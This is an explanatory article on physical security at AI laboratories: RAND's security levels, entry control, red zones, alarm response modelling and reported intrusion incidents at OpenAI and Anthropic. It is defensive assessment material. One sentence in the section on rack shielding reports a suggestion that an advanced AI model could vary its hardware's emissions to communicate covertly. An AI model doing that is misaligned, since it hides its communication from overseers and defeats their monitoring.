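# Physical security and sensor monitoring at AI laboratories, and how they are assessed

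## What is guarded at an AI laboratory, and what assurance means

Physical security at an AI laboratory consists of the locks, badges, guards, cameras and alarms that control who can get near its computers, screens and staff. It works alongside digital security, the software and procedures that protect the same things from attackers on a network. The two overlap because a person inside a building can often attach a device to a machine that nobody could reach over the internet, and because many locks and cameras are small computers on a network. The main open question is whether security assessors examine the building and the network together, and whether they should.

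Physical security and sensor monitoring matter most at frontier laboratories, whose models match or exceed the most capable of their time. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States.

### The assets and where they are

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. For models from 2023, RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model on a thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word) costs less than half a cent. Theft would be worthwhile because the thief would pay only to run the model, not to train it.

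Algorithmic insights are methods and know-how that improve AI systems, such as a training recipe or a better way of cleaning data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, gives a rough measure of their value. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief who steals weights gets one working model, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

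Cryptographic keys are short secrets that decrypt files or prove a user's identity to a computer. When a laboratory encrypts its weights, part of its security problem becomes protecting a very small key instead of a very large file. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists side-channel attacks as a neglected threat to data centres. In these attacks, an attacker measures the electromagnetic or power emissions of hardware to infer secrets such as keys. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room using equipment that cost $3,000.

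Hardware also needs guarding, even before the laboratory owns it, because someone can tamper with servers, cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. Staff need protection because an attacker may bribe, threaten or befriend them to get their badges, passwords or knowledge.

These assets are found in several kinds of place. Researchers talk, write on whiteboards and read code in offices. The weights run in data centres that the laboratory owns, in halls that it rents from an operator, and on machines that it uses through a cloud provider. Suppliers build and store equipment at their own sites, and some hold the laboratory's data. Staff also take laptops to homes, hotels and conferences. IAPS considers the gaps between vendors and providers to be among the most urgent weaknesses, because no single company is responsible for the whole defence.

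### Why a file and an idea need different protection

Frontier model weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise or dictate them, and defenders can slow down copying across a network. At one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte file takes about eleven and a half days. RAND's stricter benchmarks therefore include hardware-enforced limits on output speed, although the experts it consulted strongly disagreed about whether such limits work and how much they burden legitimate users.

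There is also little reason to move weights. Most people who use a model need its answers, not the file, so a laboratory can keep the weights on a few machines behind an interface that makes copying hard. Physical security for weights therefore mostly means guarding a small number of rooms very well. The file's size gives much less protection against someone who removes the storage device, since a drive that holds terabytes fits in a bag. Encryption helps, but RAND warns that it is not enough by itself, because an intruder who reaches the machine can leave something behind that captures the password or key when a legitimate user next logs in.

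An insight has no such bulk. In the sequel's coded expert discussions, the heading for insights as ideas includes the remark that an insight can be shared in a 30-minute call. The same insight may exist at once in code, in a design document, on a whiteboard and in the memories of a dozen people. More people also need it for their daily work, because they cannot improve a method they are not allowed to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend; their example is the attention mechanism behind modern language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Guarding a few server rooms therefore does little to protect insights. The laboratory has to consider every room where people discuss the work, and who can see in.

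### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

The 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, which are individual techniques that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks, which includes eavesdropping and side channels
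- unauthorised physical access to systems
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, meaning attacks through people

RAND lists seven attack vectors under unauthorised physical access, ranging from walking up to a machine, or leaving an infected device where an employee will find it, to armed break-in and military takeover. It supports most of the list with real cases. Attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. In Chicago, robbers overpowered a guard and took servers from a data facility that others had already broken into three times in two years. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country. In a set of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches, almost 12 percent had a physical element, though RAND cautions that its source may define "physical" differently.

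RAND considers these vectors alongside five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level is defined by the strongest class of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Physical measures and tests in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | The ordinary protection of a cloud provider's data centre |
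| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guarded data centres, restricted and logged visits, office security |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Guards or locks at all times, sweeps for intruders and hidden devices, attempted break-ins by hired testers |
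| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | More guarding, a log of all access, no devices near the weights, red-teaming of physical security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Supervised access for everyone, rigorous device inspections, protection equal to that for the most sensitive classified material |

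The levels are cumulative. RAND asked experts to score from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each technique. It then assigned measures against each technique to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it, and adjusted the result after further rounds of consultation. RAND words the levels cautiously, saying that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers and that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, although others have since drafted a standard for it.

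The step from SL2 to SL3 is the most important one for anyone who runs a building, because from SL3 on the adversary may be an employee who is authorized to enter. Up to SL2, the threat model leaves out insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

RAND's account also bears on joint assessment, because different categories of attack can be independent paths to the same weights. Extra spending against malicious code therefore does not make up for a gap in physical access. By that logic, a laboratory with SL4 software and an SL2 building is exposed to anyone who can get past the building's physical security.

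The physical half of the scale rests on less agreement than the digital half, because the experts' views varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence but relatively little on digital attacks. RAND interviewed 32 people, whom it sorts into information-security specialists from government and industry, staff of AI companies, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. It has no category for specialists in guarding buildings. RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and the physical entries in particular are best read as informed starting points.

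### Rooms, screens and speech

The July 2026 sequel keeps the attacker classes and the nine categories, and adds six vectors for a total of 44. Three of the new vectors concern what someone can see or hear: surveillance from outside the building, surveillance by a device placed inside it, and shoulder surfing (reading a screen over somebody's shoulder). The other three are former employees, elicitation (drawing secrets out of a person through seemingly innocent conversation), and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights.

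Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, as evidence for shoulder surfing. Testers entered 46 companies in eight countries and captured sensitive information by sight in 91 percent of attempts, about half of them in under 15 minutes. The experiment is ten years old and was not specific to AI laboratories, but open-plan offices are still in use.

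Five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the same five attacker classes and build on the levels for weights. A laboratory can aim for a different level for each asset, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. The first two insight levels add few physical security measures beyond the safe disposal of devices and papers. At ISL3, the laboratory clears desks and whiteboards and blocks views of sensitive work through windows.

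At ISL4, the most sensitive discussions move into soundproofed rooms, shielding stops radio signals from leaving certain spaces, and staff leave their phones outside and are searched on the way out. The perimeter has intrusion detection, which here means sensors that report entry into a protected space or movement within it. (Software that monitors computer networks is also called intrusion detection, but network intrusion detection is the clearer term.) Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must be present, or must both approve, before anyone can access the most sensitive insights.

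Under ISL5, a laboratory builds its facilities to the standards that accompany ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on building and accrediting rooms for the most sensitive classified information, known as sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Staff may discuss the protected insights only inside approved areas, nobody works on them remotely, and some employees might have to live on site.

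The twenty experts behind the sequel disagreed about these measures. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding were necessary or worth the money, while most of those with a background in intelligence thought them essential for defending against states. The groups may disagree partly because they have seen different cases, since intelligence agencies rarely publish the ones that would settle the question. The report leaves it to the laboratory to decide which insights deserve this protection.

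### From a lock to assurance

A list of measures describes what a laboratory should have. Assurance is evidence that lets someone other than the operator rely on a claim about security. Much can go wrong between listing a measure, such as a locked server room, and having that evidence.

The laboratory fits an electronic lock to the room and writes a rule that only twelve named engineers may enter. The lock and the rule together form a control. Access control is the set of rules, people and devices that determine who may enter a space and record who did. In this room, it consists of the lock, the list of engineers, the log of entries and the person who keeps the list up to date.

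Whether the control works is a separate question. The latch has to catch, the reader has to reject the badge of an engineer who has left, and the sensor on the door frame has to send a signal when somebody props the door open. RAND counts the failure to carry out a security policy as an attack vector of its own. Its examples are databases left open to the internet, but the same failure can affect doors. The worst case is a silent fault, a failure of a monitoring device or process that raises no alarm. If the door sensor sticks at "closed", the sensor feed (the stream of images, signals and records from cameras, door contacts, motion detectors and badge readers) shows the door as shut even when it is open, so the guard has no reason to check it.

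Next, an assessor checks the controls. The assessor may read the rule and look at the lock, or may present a cancelled badge, prop the door open and time how long a guard takes to come. Only the active test can reveal the stuck sensor. RAND's benchmarks move towards active testing, from internal reviews at SL1 to mandatory external reviews at SL2 and physical penetration tests at SL3. Penetration tests are authorised attempts to get in, and the people who make them are often called a red team. Every check also has a date and a scope, which is the list of buildings, systems and controls it covers. If the scope includes the server room but leaves out a rented hall with a backup copy of the weights, the result provides no evidence about the hall.

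Insurers, customers and regulators do not usually watch a laboratory's security being tested. To rely on the result, they need to know who did the test, who paid for it, what it covered, what the assessor found and whether the laboratory fixed it. RAND accepts that laboratories have good reason to withhold some of this, because a full account of a site's defences would help an attacker. But it also argues that a purely internal process is not enough once the consequences reach beyond the company, and that outsiders need to understand how a firm's measures translate into actual security. IAPS sees a common standard as a way to address this, because a company could use it to credibly signal its security to investors, insurers and customers. When IAPS wrote, no standard existed specifically for AI data centres.

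Like an insurer, the laboratory may have to rely on someone else's evidence of security. If its server room is in a rented hall, the hall's operator owns the lock, employs the guard and commissions the test. The laboratory counts the lock as an inherited control, meaning a safeguard that a supplier runs but that forms part of the laboratory's own security. It may have only the operator's certificate as evidence.

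## How entry to a site is controlled

A site that holds model weights needs several barriers between the street and the server rack, because a single barrier checks very little. A card reader can confirm that a card is valid, a fingerprint reader that a particular person is at the door, and a list of names that the person has permission to enter. Locks cannot establish whether that person has a legitimate purpose, which is much harder to check.

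### From the street to the rack

Suppose a hardware supplier sends a technician to replace a faulty part in one of the laboratory's servers. She comes often enough to have her own badge.

A visitor first reaches the perimeter, which at a data centre is usually a fence with a guarded gate. The guard checks that someone is expecting the visitor. The fence slows down anyone who tries to climb it and makes them conspicuous, because people on ordinary business use the gate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for RAND's highest security level, includes such outer layers because they raise the chance of detecting an intruder before he reaches the protected rooms. A city office often has no fence, so its perimeter is the front door.

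In the lobby, a receptionist compares a visitor's face with an identity document to confirm the visitor's name, and checks that name against the visitor list to confirm the appointment. The receptionist has to trust that the document is genuine and that the employee who made the appointment had a good reason for it.

At the first inner door, the technician holds her badge to a reader. The reader reads the card's number, a controller checks whether that number may open this door at this hour, and the latch releases. This verifies the card and its permission, but not who is holding the card. US prosecutors alleged in 2024 that a Google engineer had a colleague scan his badge at an office entrance while he was working in China, according to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*.

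A second factor narrows this gap. The technician could give away a PIN along with her card, but a fingerprint scan requires her to be there. Neither controls how many people walk through once the door unlocks. Following an authorised person through a door is called tailgating, and it often works because people hold doors open for each other.

An access control vestibule, or mantrap, guards against tailgating. It is a small space between two interlocking doors, and the inner door stays locked until the outer one has closed. The person entering waits inside while the system or a guard checks their authorisation, and a sensor can check that they are alone, so that each approval admits only one person. These checks do not show what the person is carrying or whether someone has threatened them into coming.

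She has no clearance for the room beyond, so an employee escorts her. He is the first barrier inside the building that can check her purpose, because he knows which server is faulty and can see if she opens a different one. This check depends on his attention and knowledge. If he cannot tell a power supply from a network card, he can confirm only that she stayed near the right machine.

The escort is also an insider with access, so high-security sites add a two-person rule. For sensitive computer commands the rule is called dual authorisation, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it with cryptography, for instance by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone. Two people can still collude. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose catalogue of security controls forms the basis of the draft, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less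 likely. It also tells organisations to consider emergencies, when waiting for a second approval could endanger people. The rule can also fail because the second person stops paying attention.

In a rented hall, a locked metal cage separates the laboratory's servers from those of other companies, which may be a few metres away. The cage lock checks whether a person may enter the laboratory's space, though the hall's operator may also hold a key. Inside, the technician opens the rack, the cabinet that contains the servers. An electronic lock on the rack can record which badge opened it and for how long, but not whether she replaced the faulty part, added a device or removed a drive. To establish what she did, the laboratory has to rely on the escort's account and a later inspection of the machine.

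### Red zones and black zones

The SL5 draft puts the strictest barriers around red zones, the areas where people or machines may process or store protected information. Every system with network access to that information must be inside a red zone. A black zone has no network path to the information. Because network access determines where the boundary lies, one building can contain both kinds of zone, and a red zone in a San Francisco office can be on the same network as a data centre elsewhere.

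The machines with direct access to the weights form a weight enclave, which must be in a single facility. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the enclave needs its own racks, its own room or its own building. The choice would greatly affect the cost.

The construction rules draw on ICD 705. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, because a strong door won't keep intruders out if the wall beside it stops at a suspended ceiling. Ducts and power lines must pass through without leaving a gap, and the walls must muffle speech. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must stay shut and block radio signals and the view. The draft applies only part of ICD 705, depending on the threat. A laboratory worried about stolen weights and keys may need less than one that also wants to prevent sabotage or protect algorithmic insights. Soundproofing,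 for example, matters more around a research office than around a server hall.

Solid walls do not stop side-channel attacks that exploit a machine's electromagnetic and power emissions. The US government calls the control of these emissions TEMPEST. Red zones need shielding to keep radio signals in and equipment to smooth out changes in the power supply that could reveal information, both built in from the start as far as practicable. All equipment must use wired connections, and the draft bans wireless devices.

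Racks in a weight enclave that process the protected models need their own shielding. This shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which leaves one ten-billionth of their power, though Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether racks need the full amount. The extra layer protects the laboratory if the room's shielding fails. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that an advanced AI model could vary its hardware's emissions to communicate covertly, but they give no example.

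Every red-zone entrance and exit must have a vestibule, under control PE-3(8) in the NIST catalogue. The draft adds multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect tailgating. These controls matter at exits because the draft also caps how fast data can leave a weight enclave over the network. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, so someone will sometimes have a good reason to leave with one. The vestibule requirement covers people but not their bags, so a site would have to take its search rules from elsewhere.

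Control PE-2(3) governs who may be inside. The draft gives staff one of five sensitivity levels, and only those at the highest, SenL-5, may enter a red zone without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 employees and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and everything they do must be logged. Vetting for the top two levels includes a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and interviews with the employee and referees. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company cannot vet people as thoroughly as a government can, so they consider dual authorisation especially important.

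These rules would be hard to comply with. SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights, yet every terminal on the protected network is in a red zone, so a SenL-4 researcher would need a custodian nearby for the whole working day. The laboratory could promote many researchers to SenL-5, but then the top level would no longer be a small group. The wording also leaves unclear whether a technician and her escort count as two authorised people, or whether replacing a part requires a third person.

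### Two incidents at the front door

Most attempts to enter an AI laboratory don't get close to a red zone. Two incidents in San Francisco in April 2026 tested the security of ordinary front doors.

The first is the subject of a federal case against Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to an FBI agent's sworn statement (Villalobos, 2026, *Criminal Complaint*), he threw a lit incendiary device at two neighbouring houses at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. Both belonged to the chief executive of an AI company, whom news reports identify as Sam Altman of OpenAI. The device set fire to a driveway gate, and nobody reported an injury.

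Villalobos states that Moreno-Gama arrived at the company's headquarters at about 5:00 a.m. and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Cameras filmed the staff approaching him while he held kerosene. Police arrested him at the site and found incendiary devices, a lighter and a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors.

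No court had ruled on these allegations by early July. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal firearm and explosives charges. His lawyer attributes his actions to a mental health crisis. On 8 July a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court also heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), though his lawyers were not seeking it at the time.

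Villalobos does not allege that the arsonist got inside. The doors and guards seem to have kept him out until the police came. This was only a partial success, since an arsonist can start a fire outside the door. The incident tested the strength of the doors and the speed of the guards, but not the badge system, because he made no attempt to pass as an employee.

Five days later, a man walked into Anthropic's lobby close behind an employee who had swiped a badge. A guard rushed to stop him, according to records The Wall Street Journal viewed and described in July 2026. The man showed the guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it, and said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. An Anthropic spokesman told the newspaper the company has had round-the-clock security since 2024, and that its security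 team has instructions to calm such situations and not to detain people.

The badge reader correctly verified the employee's card and released the door, but two people came in because nothing limited entry to one. The guard made up for that failure. At an unattended server room with the same reader and door, no guard would have been there to do so.

### Why the lobby and the weight room differ

Anthropic's lobby did not need a red-zone vestibule, because a lobby exists partly to receive strangers, such as visitors, couriers and job applicants. Its guards need to work out quickly whether someone is dangerous, confused or lost, and an instruction to de-escalate makes sense there. A laboratory has no reason to receive strangers in a room that holds model weights, so it can keep a short list of people who may enter and refuse everyone else without hearing their reasons.

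An entrance also has to admit people quickly enough for the number who use it. If a vestibule takes ten seconds per person, 500 employees arriving for work would need almost an hour and a half to get through. Many would have to wait on the pavement, where they would be easier to attack. The same delay is not a problem at a server room that gets a dozen visits a day.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. A tailgater in a lobby may threaten staff, but a guard can still intervene before he reaches anything else. If someone copies the weights and leaves, the laboratory cannot undo the theft. RAND's levels are about theft, so they are a poor guide to how well a lobby should protect the people in it. In June, according to police records viewed by The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic reported a man who had threatened to come to its office with a pistol over a refund. Liferaft, a company that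 scans the internet for threats for large firms, counted a sevenfold rise in digital threats against AI chiefs and data centres between late February and May, followed by a slight decline in June. Liferaft has a commercial interest in the subject, and its count does not show how many people would act on their threats.

### People who are allowed in

Entry control does little to stop authorised people from misusing their access, because their badges are genuine, their fingerprints match and their names are on the list. A case at OpenAI shows how much an ordinary employee can access.

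In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room. As an employee he could enter the building, but he had no authority to enter that room, according to the complaint described in AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the office recorded him near it about six times in September. After OpenAI discovered the recorder on 30 September, it added a camera to the room, which filmed him going in and checking behind the television.

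Executives held confidential discussions of research and strategy in the room and met government officials there around the time the device was in place, according to the prosecutors' filing reported in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Prosecutors date the installation to 28 September. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that prosecutors later said they had found on the engineer's computer dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. If both statements are right, some of the recordings predate the device behind the television.

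Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, his home country. In late November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The judge said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

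If the allegations are true, neither the front door nor whatever was supposed to keep Alfozan out of the conference room stopped him. A lock that enforced the restriction might have. But no lock or other barrier that checks only identity and permission would have stopped an executive who was allowed in the room.

Among the SL5 measures, a two-person rule would have made it much harder to plant a recorder unseen, and a search at the entrance might have found it first. Radio shielding would not stop a recorder that stores sound until its owner collects it. But a laboratory following the draft might not apply any of these measures to a room where executives only talk. Thiergart and colleagues define a black zone by the absence of a network path to protected information, so such a room could count as one even if the executives discuss the laboratory's most valuable methods there.

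## How cameras, sensors and alarms lead to a response

Barriers only slow down an intruder who has tools and enough time. To stop him, the laboratory also has to notice him and get somebody to him before he finishes. Each step takes up some of the time that the barriers add.

### From a sensor to a guard

If someone forces open the outer door of a server hall, a magnet on the door moves away from a switch in the frame, and the switch sends a signal. This device, called a door contact, is one of the simplest alarm sensors. Other sensors include a cable that can detect vibration along a fence, an infrared detector that can detect a warm body moving across a room, and a contact that can detect when someone opens a server rack.

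A control panel passes the signal to a monitoring room, which may be in the same building or in another city. The operator sees which sensor has fired and, at a well-equipped site, a few seconds of video from the nearest camera, and then has to judge what caused the alarm. The sensor may have correctly detected something harmless, such as a cleaner propping a door open. Security engineers call this a nuisance alarm. A fault in the equipment, such as a loose wire, can also set off the alarm. Most people call both kinds false alarms.

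If she believes the alarm is real, she sends guards and tells them where to go. Suppose the signal takes 5 seconds to reach her, she needs 55 seconds to judge it and 40 to brief the guards, and they need 200 to get there. The response time is then 300 seconds. If no camera covers the door, somebody may have to walk over and look before calling for help, and the total could easily reach 480 seconds.

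### When a detection comes in time

A response in 300 or 480 seconds is fast enough only if the intruder still needs longer than that to finish. In the 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, developed a method for comparing the two times at nuclear sites, called EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption). EASI estimates the chance that guards reach an intruder on one possible path before he finishes. Later programs such as SAVI and ASSESS compare many paths through a site to find the weakest.

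The central rule is that a detection counts only if the intruder's remaining delay (the time he still needs to finish when the alarm goes off) is longer than the guards' response time. A later alarm may help the police find him, but the guards will arrive too late to interrupt him.

To illustrate the rule, suppose an intruder wants to take a drive from a rack in a locked cage. He needs 30 seconds to get from the perimeter to the door, 120 to get through the door and reach the cage, 180 to get through the cage to the rack, and 240 to open the rack and remove the drive. Detection at the perimeter, door, cage or rack therefore leaves 570, 540, 420 or 240 seconds of delay, respectively. The perimeter, door and cage sensors detect him with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6.

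With a 300-second response, an alarm from any of the first three sensors leaves enough time to respond, but one from the rack sensor leaves only 240 seconds. The intruder avoids timely detection only if all three sensors miss him, so the chance of detecting him in time is 1 - 0.5 x 0.2 x 0.4 = 0.96. With a 480-second response, the cage alarm also comes too late, and the chance falls to 1 - 0.5 x 0.2 = 0.90. If the door sensor has also failed, only the perimeter sensor can detect him in time, and the chance is 0.50.

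The slower response alone lowers the chance by six percentage points, but it also makes the site much more dependent on the door sensor. With a 300-second response, a dead door sensor would lower the chance only to 0.80, because the cage alarm could still bring the guards in time. The dead sensor may go unnoticed until somebody tests it.

These figures assume that getting past one sensor does not change the chance of getting past the next. But sensors often share a power supply or a network switch. If there were a 10 percent chance that a single fault had disabled all three, the best result in the example would fall from 0.96 to about 0.86. An intruder who knows how to get past the door sensor may also know how to get past the one on the cage.

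The simple calculation also treats every time as fixed, but guards are sometimes slow and intruders sometimes quick. EASI allows for this by giving each time an average and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. The last column of the table leaves out the rack sensor and sets each standard deviation at 30 percent of the average, a common assumption with EASI.

| Average response | Door sensor | Sensors that count if times are fixed | Chance of interruption, fixed times | Chance of interruption, varying times |
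|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | Working | Perimeter, door, cage | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 300 seconds | Dead | Perimeter, cage | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 480 seconds | Working | Perimeter, door | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 480 seconds | Dead | Perimeter | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The 480-second response looks much less reliable when response and intrusion times vary. After a door alarm, the guards are only 60 seconds ahead of the intruder on average, so a modest delay makes them late. A laboratory that reports only average times could therefore considerably overestimate its protection.

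The rule also helps a laboratory decide where to spend money. A stronger rack lock that delayed the intruder by another 90 seconds would raise the delay after a cage alarm from 420 to 510 seconds. The cage sensor would then count even with a 480-second response, and the fixed-time result would return to 0.96. Adding the same 90 seconds at the fence would not help if no sensor detected him until he was over it, because delay helps the guards only after they have been alerted.

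In Sandia's approach, the chance of stopping an intruder is the chance that guards arrive in time to interrupt him multiplied by the separate chance that they win the encounter. The distinction matters at an AI laboratory because guards instructed to calm people down and not detain them, like those in Anthropic's lobby, may arrive promptly and still have to wait for the police.

The laboratory also has to decide by what point guards must stop the intruder. If he is stealing a drive, the deadline may be the moment he leaves the site, because guards can still catch him on the way out. If he is sabotaging a cooling system, it is the moment he causes the damage. EASI is poorly suited to an employee with a valid badge, because the doors do not delay her and she can spread the work over several weeks.

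### ICD 705's response times

ICD 705, which sets US rules for classified rooms, limits response time to 5 minutes for open storage and 15 minutes for closed storage, according to the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues. In open storage, staff may leave classified material out in the room when they go home. In closed storage, they lock it in an approved safe first, which gives guards more time because an intruder has another barrier to get through.

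Model weights in use are closer to open storage, because servers run day and night and staff can't lock them in a safe at the end of a shift, though they could lock up a backup drive. A laboratory borrowing from ICD 705 would therefore have good reason to choose the 5-minute limit for its server rooms.

Neither limit guarantees that guards arrive in time. The 5-minute limit equals the 300-second response in the example, where it works well. A 15-minute response would be longer than the delay remaining after any of the four sensors, so if the times were fixed, the guards would always be late. An assessor who checks the response time also needs to know how long the barriers would delay an intruder after the first sensor likely to detect the intrusion, and whether the response time includes the minutes the operator spends judging the alarm.

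### Twenty thousand alarms a year

The operator's judgement is slow partly because most alarms are false. If a site has 400 sensors and each gives only one false alarm a week, the site gets about 20,800 false alarms a year, or one every 25 minutes. A single alarm from the year's one real intrusion would be one of 20,801.

Sending a guard to each false alarm would take nearly 3,500 hours a year at ten minutes a visit. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but the sensors would also miss more intruders. Requiring two sensors to agree before an alarm sounds makes false alarms very rare, but it also reduces detection. If each sensor detects an intruder with probability 0.8, and they miss independently, both will fire in only 64 percent of cases. Two sensors with one unrelated false alarm a week each would fire within ten seconds of each other about once in 580 years. In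 practice, false alarms would coincide more often because a power surge or a thunderstorm can set off both sensors at once.

People are also poor at watching for rare events. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and to report occasional double steps. They missed about 15 percent in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

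Neither experiment involved guards at a data centre, and responding to an alarm is a different task from watching a screen for two hours. But real intrusions at a laboratory are far rarer than the targets in either experiment, and an operator who has dismissed 57 alarms since yesterday has learned that dismissing them is almost always right.

In the worked example, if the operator wrongly dismisses half of all genuine alarms, the probabilities at the first three sensors fall to 0.25, 0.4 and 0.3. With a 300-second response, the chance of interruption drops from 0.96 to about 0.69, and faster guards would not make up the loss. The 0.69 figure assumes that she judges each alarm independently. She might instead blame the second alarm on the same fox as the first, or she might become suspicious because two alarms went off in a line leading towards the server room. Unannounced tests, in which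 a colleague sets off a sensor as an intruder would, show how she responds and give her a reason to pay attention.

Automated video analysis can take over some of the watching. The software looks for a person in an area that should be empty, or for someone crossing a line, and sends the operator a short clip. It does not tire, so it suits long, uneventful nights, but it can also produce too many false alerts. If it checks one clip a minute from each of 200 cameras and wrongly flags one harmless clip in 10,000, the operator gets about 29 false alerts a day.

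A claim that software detects 95 percent of intruders means little without the software's false-alarm rate. In its Activities in Extended Video evaluations, NIST scores systems on how many activities they miss at a fixed false-alarm rate. A laboratory needs both rates measured with its own cameras and lighting, because results from a vendor's sample clips are weak evidence of how the software will perform in a dim aisle between server racks.

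Software that detects a person on camera cannot tell from the picture alone whether that person should be there. This matters less in an empty server hall at night, where any person is suspicious, than in an office during the day, when employees routinely walk past meeting rooms. To identify someone who has no business in a room, the software would also need badge records and the room's calendar, and the laboratory would have to accept much closer surveillance of its staff.

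### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, shows the uses and limits of ordinary office cameras. He has pleaded not guilty, so most of what follows is allegation.

Prosecutors say an OpenAI employee accused of planting a recording device in the company's offices used an internal productivity tool to ask about buildings, meeting rooms and the locations of executives' meetings with outside partners. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife between 24 and 30 September 2026 to ask about building and installing an audio recorder. The device was allegedly installed on 28 September.

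OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting. The device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI told AP that it had used its own AI models to examine the device and identify the employee who had planted it.

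The room had no camera in September, so the footage of Alfozan from that month comes from elsewhere in the office. Reports of the complaint differ on how often the footage shows him near the room, from about six times to "nearly a dozen" in AP's account. A camera OpenAI added later recorded him looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder.

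The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket, according to a prosecutors' memorandum reported by CBS News. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*.

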